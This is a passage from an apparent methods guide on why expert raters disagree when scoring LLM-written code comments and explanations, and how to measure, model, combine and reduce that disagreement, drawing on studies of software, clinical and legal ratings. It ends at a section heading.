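MITRE's ICC of 0.22 for truth in assembly comments could reflect comments of similar quality or inconsistent raters, which have very different practical consequences. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 points and each rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.42, a panel of five has a reliability of 0.22. Doubling both standard deviations, to 0.20 and 0.84, leaves the reliability unchanged. With the smaller values, the raters are fairly consistent and it hardly matters which comments the team publishes. With the larger values, two experts could easily give the same comment a 2 and a 4.

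MITRE's single-rater reliability of 0.05 means that real differences between comments made up about 5% of the variance in individual scores. On a scale from 1 to 4, that variance can be at most 2.25, which happens when half the scores are 1 and half are 4. The standard deviation of true quality was therefore at most √(0.0534 × 2.25) = 0.35 points. With a more realistic spread of scores, it would be about 0.2. Using the upper end of the reliability's confidence interval raises the maximum to 0.6.

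A very large panel would probably have given most of the assembly comments similar average scores for truth. The comments may have been about equally accurate, or the experts may have applied such different standards that their disagreements cancelled out in the average. An average of 3 can come from five scores of 3 or from a mixture of 2s, 3s and 4s.

The paper has neither a table of score combinations nor the separate variances, either of which would distinguish these cases. A new study could also include some plainly false comments. If the experts agreed on those but not on the rest, that would show they can recognize a false comment, and the low ICC for the rest would probably reflect how similar the remaining comments are.

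When nearly all scores are the same, the average difference between raters is more informative than their correlation. Kuroki and colleagues reported both for whether an explanation took account of the latest results, a criterion on which almost every model did well. One author and a pair of LLM judges scored 30 explanations from 0 to 2. The correlation between their scores was only 0.28, but the average difference was 0.25 points. The judges' scores were therefore usually close to the author's, but of little use for ranking the explanations.

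## Why experts disagree, and how to combine their ratings

Researchers need some idea of why experts' scores differ before they combine them. Averaging works well if the differences are random errors, which partly cancel out, but less well if one expert is always harsh or wants something different from a comment.

### Five causes of disagreement

One expert might give a comment on the made-up function `trim_log` a 4 while another gives it a 2. They could disagree for at least five reasons, and each needs a different treatment.

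| Cause | Example | Pattern in the scores | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and fatigue | A tired rater reads "newest" as "oldest" | Scattered differences that change when the rater scores the comment again | Re-rating |
| Rater severity | One rater hardly ever gives a 4 | A steady gap between raters who rank the comments alike | Balanced assignment, or a statistical model that estimates severity |
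| Unequal knowledge | Only one rater knows that another program writes to the log | Differences on comments that depend on outside knowledge | Adjudication, with the evidence in front of everyone |
| Different readings of the rubric | One rater counts an omission as an untruth | The same split whenever a certain kind of comment comes up | A clearer rubric, then re-rating |
| Different views of good documentation | One rater wants the code's purpose explained and another wants brevity | The same split, even with a clear rubric and agreed facts | Separate reporting by viewpoint |

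Different causes of disagreement can produce similar rating patterns, so it is often impossible to identify the cause from scores alone. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator labelled 66.7% of the items as stigmatizing, while two experienced annotators labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have been more severe, or may have misunderstood the guidelines, which the team later revised.

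Differences in knowledge between raters can also look like differences in severity. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal texts, two of five annotators were stricter than the rest and tended to agree with each other. The paper suggests that legal expertise may have allowed them to infer context. If so, a majority vote would let the other three outvote the annotators who knew the most.

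Disagreement can be easier to identify when it comes from different readings of a rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer scored by three examiners and three LLM judges. All six identified the same missing citation, but the regulations didn't specify how to score such an answer. In all three disputed cases of this kind, one examiner read the regulations strictly, the other two read them generously, and the LLM judges gave scores in between.

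The examiners' written comments made that diagnosis possible. Asking raters to explain each disputed score in a sentence is probably the easiest way to find out why they disagree.

### Three raters at a Dutch bank

Reefman's (2024) master's thesis, *Using LLMs to aid developers with code comprehension in codebases*, describes several of these causes of disagreement in one small panel. Reefman was building a tool to help developers at a large Dutch bank understand unfamiliar code. To choose its settings, he had three people score 768 LLM explanations of code from an open-source Java project. Two small models, Llama 3 and Mistral, wrote the explanations using eight selections of background information.

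Two of the raters were experts from the bank and the third was Reefman's university supervisor. Each scored 512 explanations, so every explanation had two scores. They used a single scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incorrect information and hallucinations |
| 2 | Irrelevant information |
| 3 | Somewhat relevant, but not necessarily helpful |
| 4 | Useful for understanding the code |
| 5 | Useful for both a basic and a deeper understanding |

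Reefman merged scores of 1 and 2 into "bad" and 4 and 5 into "good" for the agreement figures. The averages and correlations below are calculated from the thesis's tables of scores and do not appear in the thesis itself. Each pair of raters had 256 explanations in common.

| Raters | Average scores | Same category | Cohen's kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 and P1 | 3.79 and 3.09 | 41% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
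| P0 and P2 | 3.63 and 3.71 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| P1 and P2 | 2.95 and 3.67 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Differences in severity can't be the main reason the experts disagreed. P1 was clearly the harshest, rating 86 of the 256 explanations bad, while P0 rated only 20 of them bad. But a steady gap between two raters doesn't lower their correlation, so if P1 had simply scored everything lower, the correlations would be high. P0 and P2 were about equally severe, and their scores were still almost unrelated.

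The scale probably contributed to the disagreement, because its lowest rating is about truth and its higher ratings are about usefulness. An explanation that is mostly helpful but contains one error fits the descriptions of both a 1 and a 4. Reefman suggests that P0 and P2 favored explanations that pointed the reader in the right direction, while P1 cared more about overall correctness.

In one case, two raters gave an explanation of some error-handling code a 2 and a 4. The rater who gave the 2 called it "sort of right" but thought it neglected how the rest of the program used that logic. The other noticed that it was imprecise about which type of error mattered, but liked a paragraph that went beyond the code to suggest uses for the code. Both raters saw flaws but weighted them differently. Separate scales for truth and usefulness would have let them record both the flaw and the benefit.

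Only 11 of the 768 explanations got a 1 from one rater and a 5 from the other. Reefman treats this low number as encouraging, but extreme scores were uncommon. If each rater had assigned the same mix of scores at random, we would expect about 17 such cases.

A few weeks later, all three raters scored the 11 explanations again and gave reasons. Only one explanation still had both a 1 and a 5. It mentioned "your onboarding process", a phrase leaked from the model's instructions. One rater thought this made no sense, while another thought the explanation answered the question well despite the leak. The new 1 came from the rater who had not scored this explanation the first time.

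Reefman attributes the improvement to the raters being less tired and less used to seeing the same code. That may be partly right, since 512 explanations is a lot even in three batches with days off between them. But explanations selected for extreme disagreement would show less of it the second time anyway, because the first scores were partly due to chance. In six of the 11 cases, the highest and lowest scores were still at least three points apart.

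The reasons point to different causes in different cases:

- P2 had given one explanation a 5 with a comment that it confused more than it enlightened. The second time, P2 gave it a 1. The 5 was almost certainly a slip.
- P0 twice gave a 5 to an explanation that listed a returned value among the variables the code assigns. P0 admitted that this was technically not an answer to the question but found it very useful, and put the disagreement with P1 down to a "different approach". P1 moved only from a 1 to a 2.
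- One explanation described a method as serving mainly for testing. P0 looked it up and concluded that this was true. P1 and P2 still thought it was false.

Searching the code may not settle the last disagreement, because "mainly for testing" could mean either that most of the method's callers are tests, which a search can count, or that the method is intended for testing.

### Three psychiatrists

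The strongest evidence that some disagreement isn't error comes from outside software. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 LLM responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples. They then worked alone, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which of four models had written it.

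The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to at most 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about responses on ADHD.

The lowest ICC was for boundaries (how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do). Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. From the numbers alone, C seems to be a severe rater who barely distinguished between responses.

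The interviews afterwards gave a better explanation. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the model can't determine how isolated a user is or whom they might consult. Few responses did this. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and rereading the responses would not bring their scores together.

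Some of the paper's statistical arguments are weaker. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that some psychiatrists scored high when others scored low. But a consistent gap between psychiatrists' scores is enough to make alpha negative, because alpha counts it as disagreement when one rater scores higher than another overall. The ICC was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' rankings were, if anything, weakly similar.

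The researchers also argue that C had a consistent outlook because C gave the lowest scores for quality and saw the most potential for harm. C's averages on the two harm scales were the highest, at 4.73 and 4.78, but the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale. If that is right, C saw the least potential for harm, and this argument fails.

The evidence that the experts disagreed on principle is therefore strong for boundaries and more tentative for the other seven qualities. Nobody scored a response twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from slips. People can also invent tidy reasons for their scores afterward. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and note that three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the whole profession.

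### Claims that someone can check

One of the psychiatrists told the interviewers that "there's no blood test for a good response," but experts can check many claims about code by running it. If two experts disagree about whether `trim_log` deletes the oldest or the newest lines, they can run it on a five-line file and see which lines remain.

Raters seem to agree more on questions with a definite answer. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had native speakers of eleven languages check LLM answers and compared their labels with those of a fixed judge. Kappa was 0.93 for whether an answer was correct, but 0.09 for whether a wrong answer showed one particular type of reasoning failure. The speakers and the judge had differently worded instructions for the second question, which may explain part of the drop.

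Even when a claim can be checked, raters may not check it properly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge LLM-written assertions in short functions. These assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognized only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

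With error rates like these, adding raters doesn't help much. If three programmers vote on each assertion and make mistakes independently at those rates, the majority would correctly judge 83% of the correct assertions and 48% of the incorrect ones. Larger panels would do better on the correct assertions and slightly worse on the incorrect ones.

Testing an assertion can reveal an error that a vote among experts misses. One incorrect assertion in the study described a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The assertion looks plausible, but it fails for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] because it wrongly requires the 1 to appear twice in the result. One expert who tries that input has better evidence than ten who approve the assertion after only reading it.

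So if experts disagree about whether a comment is true, researchers should normally look for the answer rather than average the scores. Exceptions include claims about why a programmer wrote the code when nobody can ask the programmer. Judging usefulness is much closer to the psychiatrists' situation, since two experts can agree about what is true in a comment and still want different comments.

### Severity and unbalanced assignment

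Severity does little harm when every rater scores every comment and the study only compares models. It becomes a problem when raters score different comments, either by design or because some don't finish, as in the MITRE study.

Suppose models A and B write 100 comments each, and the two sets are equally good. Dana and Erik divide the comments between them, and Erik rates one point lower than Dana would. He happens to get 60 of A's comments and 40 of B's.

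| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's average | 3.0 (40 comments) | 3.0 (60 comments) |
| Erik's average | 2.0 (60 comments) | 2.0 (40 comments) |
| Overall average | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Neither rater saw any difference between the models, but B leads by 0.2 points. In general,

false lead = gap in severity × difference in the harsh rater's share

which here is 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.2. Having more comments makes things worse, because the false lead stays the same while the apparent precision grows. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the lead is 1.8 standard errors with 100 comments per model and 5.6 with 1,000. A standard significance test would then report an overwhelming victory for B.

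In the Dutch data, the explanations from one of the eight set-ups averaged 3.45 and those from another averaged 3.49. P1, the harsh rater, gave 72 of the 192 scores for the first set-up but only 58 for the second. Because P1 scored about 0.7 points lower than the others, this uneven assignment alone would produce a gap of 0.05, slightly more than the actual gap.

The simplest remedy is to have the same person score every model's comment on a given piece of code. Riley and colleagues tested the equivalent on translations, and they also recommend giving all raters an equal share of the work. They only weakly recommend converting each rater's scores to z-scores, by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This correction helped most in studies that had not followed their other advice.

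Z-scoring assumes that any difference between raters' averages is due to severity. That is correct in the example, so the false lead disappears. But if Erik had scored only A's comments and Dana only B's, subtracting their averages would make the two models look equal however much they differed. No statistical method can separate severity from quality in that case without further assumptions. The raters need to score some of the same comments, or each needs a random share of both models' comments.

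With such overlap, a mixed model can estimate severity and quality together. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the comment + effect of the rater + error

For Dana and Erik, the model would attribute the one-point gap to the raters and estimate no difference between A and B. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a broader family of such models for analysing AI benchmarks.

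Treating severity as a fixed number of points is crude on a short scale, because a harsh rater can't go below 1 and a flawless comment may get the top score from everyone. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, works with the odds of adjacent scores instead. For a 4 rather than a 3, it is

log(chance of a 4 ÷ chance of a 3) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

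Quality describes the comment, and severity describes the rater. Difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as completeness, and the threshold is how big a step it is from a 3 to a 4. Suppose that quality minus difficulty minus threshold is 0.5. When choosing between a 3 and a 4, a rater with a severity of 0 will choose the 4 about 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 will choose it about 38% of the time.

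Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 people rated news summaries from 19 sources. Their version also allowed for centrality, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. T5 had the highest raw average among the LLMs, but after the adjustment, two LLMs trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its scores from a severe rater who also favored the middle of the scale.

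The researchers conclude that some systems looked good only because lenient raters scored them. This is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater's consistent leniency or harshness should largely have cancelled out. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, after failing to estimate a version that covered the differences between sources. Comparing these separate estimates requires an assumption that puts them on the same scale, and the new ranking may depend on that assumption. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

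A Rasch model can also show that a scale is faulty. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate online comments for hate speech. On the question about violence, the LLMs agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758, but the estimated thresholds between the five answers were out of order. That means at least one answer was never the most likely choice, however violent or harmless the comment. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the scale or the raters, rather than adjust the model until the problem goes away. Reefman's scale, which switches from truth to usefulness after the first step, would be worth testing this way.

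Estimating a rater's severity requires deciding what counts as severity. A model that corrects for severity would treat psychiatrist C's low scores for boundaries as harshness and raise them by more than a point. The adjusted scores would be closer together, but they would hide C's objection that nearly all the responses lacked a necessary warning.

### Re-rating, adjudication and deference

Re-rating is an easy first step, because it lets raters correct slips without having to persuade each other. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators independently answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 recorded agent tasks. On one question they agreed only 65.0% of the time, so both independently answered it again for every task, and agreement rose to 74.2%. The researchers did not keep repeating the process until agreement reached a target; doing so would have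 made the final figure meaningless.

The remaining disagreements were adjudicated in a meeting where the annotators had to refer to the evidence, and the original labels were kept. Only those labels can show how reliable the annotators were, because agreement is always perfect once every disagreement has been settled.

Adjudication is more informative if someone also records why the raters differed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed questions about patients that two annotators had answered differently. The haematologist chose an answer and sorted the disagreements into types, including those in which both annotators were right but one gave more detail. Similarly, neither expert needs correcting if one says that `trim_log` "shortens the file" and the other says that it "keeps the last 1,000 lines".

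When raters discuss their scores, a junior programmer may defer to the engineer who designed the system, whether or not the engineer is right about the comment. The published scores then appear to combine two experts' opinions when they reflect only one. Jafari and colleagues decided against longer calibration partly because the ratings might then have measured conformity rather than professional judgement.

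None of these studies measured deference, but researchers could easily look for it by counting how often each rater gives way. If two raters settle 40 disagreements and the junior one gives way in 34, the split is far too lopsided to be chance. The senior rater may still have been usually right, so the researchers should check a sample of the truth scores against the code. They can also reduce the risk of deference by having both raters write down their reasons before they talk, and by asking a third expert to decide from those reasons without knowing who wrote which.

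Raters can discuss their disagreements and average any scores that still differ. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed only the items where their scores differed by more than one point. They resolved most of these disagreements. For the rest, the researchers kept both scores and used the average.

### Averaging or preserving disagreement

One reason to average the ratings is that a team choosing one model needs a single ranking, and an average treats every expert equally. Averaging also reduces the effect of slips, which raters make even when they have no strong convictions. It also guards against reading too much into disagreements within a small panel. Any three people will differ in some way, but a real difference in viewpoint should appear again when the same people score new comments.

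The argument for preserving disagreement is that an average can describe an opinion nobody holds. This applies to both Reefman's scale and MITRE's usefulness scale. Jafari and colleagues go further and call averaging a policy choice, because it creates a compromise standard that no expert chose or would defend.

Averages also depend on who is on the panel. Suppose maintainers of a program give model A's terse comments a 4 and model B's longer ones a 2, while newcomers do the reverse. A wins by 3.2 to 2.8 if the panel has three maintainers and two newcomers, but B wins by the same margin if it has two maintainers and three newcomers. Reporting the two groups separately gives the same result for both panels, and is more useful because the team can then decide which readers the documentation is for.

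Jafari and colleagues suggest calculating reliability for each quality before deciding how to combine the scores, and asking experts to state their approach before they start. For documentation, raters might say whether they think a comment should explain the code's purpose or only its behaviour, and whether they are judging it as a maintainer or for a newcomer. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending the most disputed items for further review. This would suit comments on code that can delete data, where one expert's objection may matter more than four approvals.

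When raters disagree about whether a comment is true, it is usually better to check the disputed claims and publish the settled result. Usefulness scores are usually better handled by averaging within groups of raters who want the same thing from a comment and reporting each group separately. Publishing each rater's scores lets readers do either. Reefman's tables, for example, show that P0 and P2 were equally severe and still disagreed, which nobody could have worked out from the averages.

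## Rubrics, training and smaller judgements

Averaging or adjusting scores can't help much if the experts interpreted the question differently. Researchers can often prevent this by changing what they ask and how they prepare the raters. Two datasets of code summaries suggest how much difference these changes might make.

*Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) collected 6,253 evaluations of summaries of Java code from 226 developers. The developers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for conciseness, fluency and content adequacy, which is close to completeness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that agreement on content adequacy was only about 0.2, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

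They therefore made their own dataset of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. Nine people with master's degrees in computing, four of whom also had PhDs, divided the work so that three of them scored each summary. They used nearly the same three scales, but with written guidelines for every score. Their alphas were much higher:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.69 |
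| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Crupi and colleagues credit the guidelines, but the judges and the code were also different. Their judges had a background in code summarization and gave nearly 390 evaluations each, against about 28 for each of the 226 developers, so they had far more practice. They worked on the longest functions in a programming benchmark.

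The new summaries probably also varied more in quality. The older ones came from systems published in 2020 or earlier, while the new ones came from the original programmers and five LLMs of very different ability. On the Java functions, average content adequacy ranged from 2.88 for the worst source to 4.68 for the best, but average conciseness ranged only from 4.45 to 4.92. Alpha tends to fall when quality varies less, which may be why it was much lower for conciseness even though the judges had guidelines for both.

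A wider spread in quality is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If the raters in both studies were equally inconsistent, the standard deviation of true quality would have to be about four times as large in the new data to raise alpha from 0.2 to 0.81. A spread that wide would hardly fit on a five-point scale unless the older ratings were tightly bunched. The nine judges were therefore probably more consistent, but their background, their practice or the guidelines could explain this. To test the effect of the guidelines, researchers would need to give them to a random half of the raters and have both halves score the same summaries.

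### One property per scale

Both datasets have a separate scale for each quality, which avoids the problem with the scale at the Dutch bank, where a 1 was about truth and a 4 was about usefulness. But a scale with one name can still measure two things. These are the guidelines that Crupi and colleagues gave for fluency and understandability, in paraphrase:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Easy to understand without specific domain knowledge |
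| 4 | Easy to understand, but may require some domain knowledge |
| 3 | Easy to understand for developers who have worked on the system |
| 2 | Hard to understand, but grammatical |
| 1 | Hard to understand and ungrammatical |

This is much more helpful than labels such as "good" and "fair". A judge who understands a summary only because they already know the program has a clear reason to give it a 3. But between 3 and 2 the criterion changes from the reader's knowledge to grammar, so a clear summary with a grammatical mistake doesn't fit any score. LLMs rarely write ungrammatical English, so the lowest score was probably of little use.

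### How PDSQI-9 was built

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is a more thoroughly developed rubric. Doctors use it to rate LLM-written summaries of a patient's earlier medical notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted it from an older questionnaire about notes that doctors write themselves.

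The panel first reviewed the literature and chose the qualities to measure, adding citations and stigmatizing language to the older list. It then wrote definitions and scoring instructions. Finally, three senior physicians on the panel tried the instrument, and the panel revised it until all three agreed on the wording. As panel members, they were more likely than a newcomer to find the instructions clear.

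The thoroughness scale shows what the work achieved. An omission is "pertinent" if the missing information would prompt the doctor to do something, such as ordering a bone scan that a specialist recommended. If the specialist had already ordered the scan, leaving it out would be only "potentially pertinent". A summary gets a 5 if it has neither kind of omission, a 4 for some potentially pertinent ones, a 3 for one pertinent omission and a 1 for more than one. Raters can therefore count omissions instead of deciding whether a summary covers "most" of what matters. (There is still a small gap. A summary with one omission of each kind falls between a 3 and a 2, which requires one pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones.)

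The instructions also cover some hard cases. For example, if a doctor's note contains a mistake and the summary repeats it, the summary still counts as accurate. Without that rule, one rater might spot the mistake and mark the summary down while another would not.

A similar scale for the truth of code comments might look like this:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every statement is true |
| 3 | Something is false, but relying on it would not lead anyone to misuse the code |
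| 2 | One false statement could lead someone to misuse the code |
| 1 | More than one false statement could do so |

A comment saying that the hypothetical function `trim_log` "deletes the newest lines and saves the rest" would get a 2, because a programmer who believed it might destroy the wrong part of a log. On MITRE's scale, raters would have to decide whether the comment was "mostly true". Raters could still count "saves the rest" as a second false statement and give a 1 instead of a 2, so the rubric should specify that a mistake repeated in different words counts only once.

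### Practice before rating

Five junior physicians and two senior ones used PDSQI-9 to evaluate the summaries. Three trainers, the same physicians who had tested the instrument, first scored three example cases and used them in a live training session. The raters could ask questions and raise disagreements during the practice days that followed. Each rater then scored three more cases alone. Before starting the main study, the researchers established that the raters agreed, though they don't say how much agreement they required.

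The seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of up to 200 summaries. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, who later reused the data, put the average time at about ten minutes per evaluation, which makes about 130 hours in all. These are the reliability figures for five of the raters:

| Quality | ICC(3,k), average of five | Krippendorff's alpha |
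|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Succinctness | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Thoroughness | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Organization | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Usefulness | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Synthesis | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The two columns differ because the ICC measures the reliability of five physicians' average rating, while alpha is closer to the reliability of one physician's rating. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the overall ICC of 0.867 into 0.57 for a single rater, almost the same as alpha. The second column is therefore more relevant to a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each summary.

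The published confidence interval for the overall ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is far too narrow for so few summaries. The same table gives Cronbach's alpha, which equals this form of the ICC when calculated across raters. The intervals for alpha are more believable, such as 0.67 to 0.82 for usefulness.

The sample also made agreement easier, because the researchers deliberately included summaries of widely varying quality. Two smaller models wrote half of the summaries and were given only instructions to make mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the other half from a random mixture of good and bad instructions. The physicians scored the summaries meant to be best well above those meant to be worst, which is evidence that the scores are valid. But a careful GPT-4o summary is easy to tell from a deliberately bad one, and reliability would probably be lower if the physicians were rating several good systems. Comprehensibility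 already shows this effect, because the models wrote clearly even when told not to. No summary got a 1 for comprehensibility, and the reliability of the average score was only 0.50.

No group of physicians rated the summaries without training, so the study can't show how much the training helped. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Agreement improved after discussion between rounds at Atlassian and in the study by Kabir and colleagues, who also simplified their categories. The three psychiatrists still disagreed widely after training together, because they had different ideas of a good response.

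Feedback in practice rounds can also teach raters to copy the trainer. If the trainer wrongly thinks a comment is true, well-trained raters will agree on the mistake. It is safer for raters to practise on comments that someone has checked by running the code, and for the trainer to explain the evidence along with the right score. Researchers can then test the raters on new comments and compare their answers with the facts as well as with one another's.

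### Fewer scale points

A rubric with fewer scores leaves less room for disagreement, but it may hide differences that matter. Anna and Ben, the two made-up raters, gave six of ten comments the same score for truth, for a kappa of 0.46. If we merge 3 with 4 and 1 with 2, they agree on nine comments and kappa rises to 0.78. Their judgements are the same, but the merged scale no longer distinguishes "everything true" from "mostly true", which matters to anyone who publishes documentation. If we instead separate comments with a 4 from all the rest, they agree on eight and kappa is only 0.55.

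Merging rating options is reasonable if nobody will act on the lost distinction. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings on a five-point agreement scale, then merged "partially agree" with "agree" and "partially disagree" with "disagree". The physicians had already finished rating, so the study doesn't show whether people rate more consistently when they see only three options.

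Raters can disagree even on a yes-or-no question if it is vague. PDSQI-9 includes a question about whether a summary needed abstraction, meaning that it should have combined the details into a broader conclusion. The physicians were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries, compared with the 6.25% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

Some researchers use finer scales. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* reports that Roy and colleagues also had their developers score overall quality from 0 to 100. Such a scale lets raters express small preferences, but the difference between a 71 and a 74 is unclear.

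### Judging one statement at a time

Raters can also judge a long text in pieces, as with the fact lists used for completeness and the entity labels used for hallucination. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly checks code reviews against a fixed list of issues.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this approach in *LongEval*. They surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that people had rated summaries in only 44, of which 37 used ratings of whole summaries. They then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three raters scored how faithful each whole summary was to its source. In the other, three raters marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

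The table shows how far apart the raters' scores for the same summary were, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Much of this improvement comes from averaging. Suppose a rater's slips give each clause judgement a standard deviation of 40 points. Over 25 clauses, the slips partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the overall score is 40 ÷ √25 = 8 points. But averaging doesn't remove a steady habit, such as accepting only what the source states outright, because it makes the rater strict about every clause.

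The biggest improvement was for the stories, but that comparison is also the least controlled, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with its own raters. Raters' scores can also get closer together because every summary scores about the same, which wouldn't help anyone rank the summaries. That probably isn't the main explanation here, because the clause scores also gave more precise correlations with automatic measures. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

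Bologna and colleagues tested whether the approach works for qualities other than truth. They took 100 medical questions from real patients, each with answers from a doctor, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, each responsible for half of the questions. They rated the answers as a whole and also rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer. The figures are Randolph's coefficient, after the researchers merged the five scores into three:

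| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into a yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge correctness sentence by sentence and relevance across the whole answer. This is sensible, because a physician can check one claim against medical knowledge but may need the rest of the answer to see why a sentence is there. The low agreement about risks also makes sense, since raters had to think of warnings that an answer should have included.

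The figures are weaker evidence for the advice than they appear, especially for correctness. Sentence ratings averaged about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly all were at the top. If the physicians had chosen at random which few sentences to mark incorrect, Randolph's coefficient would still be about 0.8 to 0.9, so the observed 0.90 doesn't show that they agreed on which sentences were wrong. Scores for whole answers varied more, and random ratings with the same average would give about 0.4 to 0.7, so the observed 0.74 is better evidence of agreement.

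The correctness of answers written by doctors averaged only 0.78 when physicians rated whole answers, but 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. The doctors' answers were shorter than the LLMs', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked them down for brevity. If so, ratings of whole comments could be unfair to terse programmers in the same way. The whole-answer ratings may also reflect real faults, such as a missing qualification that made true sentences misleading when read together.

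The physicians spent 460 seconds per answer when they rated each sentence and 239 when they rated the answer as a whole. To save time, raters can judge a random sample of the sentences. Scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six, but the three are part of the six, so the correlation would be about 0.7 even if every rating were random noise. Krishna and colleagues found that judging half of the clauses preserved the ranking of summaries fairly well but increased the differences between raters by 30 to 40%. A sample can also miss the one false clause in an otherwise accurate text.

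Raters still have to read the whole source. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in some summaries and highlighted the passages of the story that seemed relevant to each clause. The highlights made no real difference to accuracy (93% without them, 92% with them), and most of the raters they questioned thought they had to read the full text. The same is probably true of code, where a line that looks irrelevant may change the value of a variable.

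Splitting a text helps only if the text is long enough to split. Krishna and colleagues point out that a one-sentence summary has only two or three clauses. Most of the line comments in MITRE's study must be at least that short, so splitting them would have helped its assembly panel little. The method is much better suited to a page of architecture documentation, which might contain 50 statements, only two of them false.

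### Choosing the better of two comments

Raters can compare two comments for the same code and choose the better one, instead of scoring each comment. This removes the effect of some raters scoring more harshly than others. Erik, the made-up rater who scores everything a point lower than Dana, would make the same choices as Dana if they ranked the comments in the same order.

With more than two sources, researchers can combine the choices using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each source has a strength and

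chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If experts prefer model A's comments to B's 75% of the time, A is three times as strong as B. If they also prefer B's to C's 75% of the time, A is nine times as strong as C and should win 90% of their comparisons. If A wins only 60% against C, the experts are probably not using a single standard. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity.

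The main drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they don't show whether the better comment is good enough to publish, since both may be false. The work also grows quickly with more sources, and five sources make ten pairs for every function. "Better" can also be as vague as "useful", as it was when Grandel and colleagues asked one question about four different tasks.

In the survey that Krishna and colleagues report in *LongEval*, 13 papers compared summaries instead of scoring them, but *LongEval* doesn't test which method gives better agreement. With comparisons, as with scores, experts will agree less about two comments of similar quality. A fair test would have one group of experts compare and score the same comments, then have a second group repeat both tasks to see which method gave more similar rankings across the groups.

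### What raters hear beforehand

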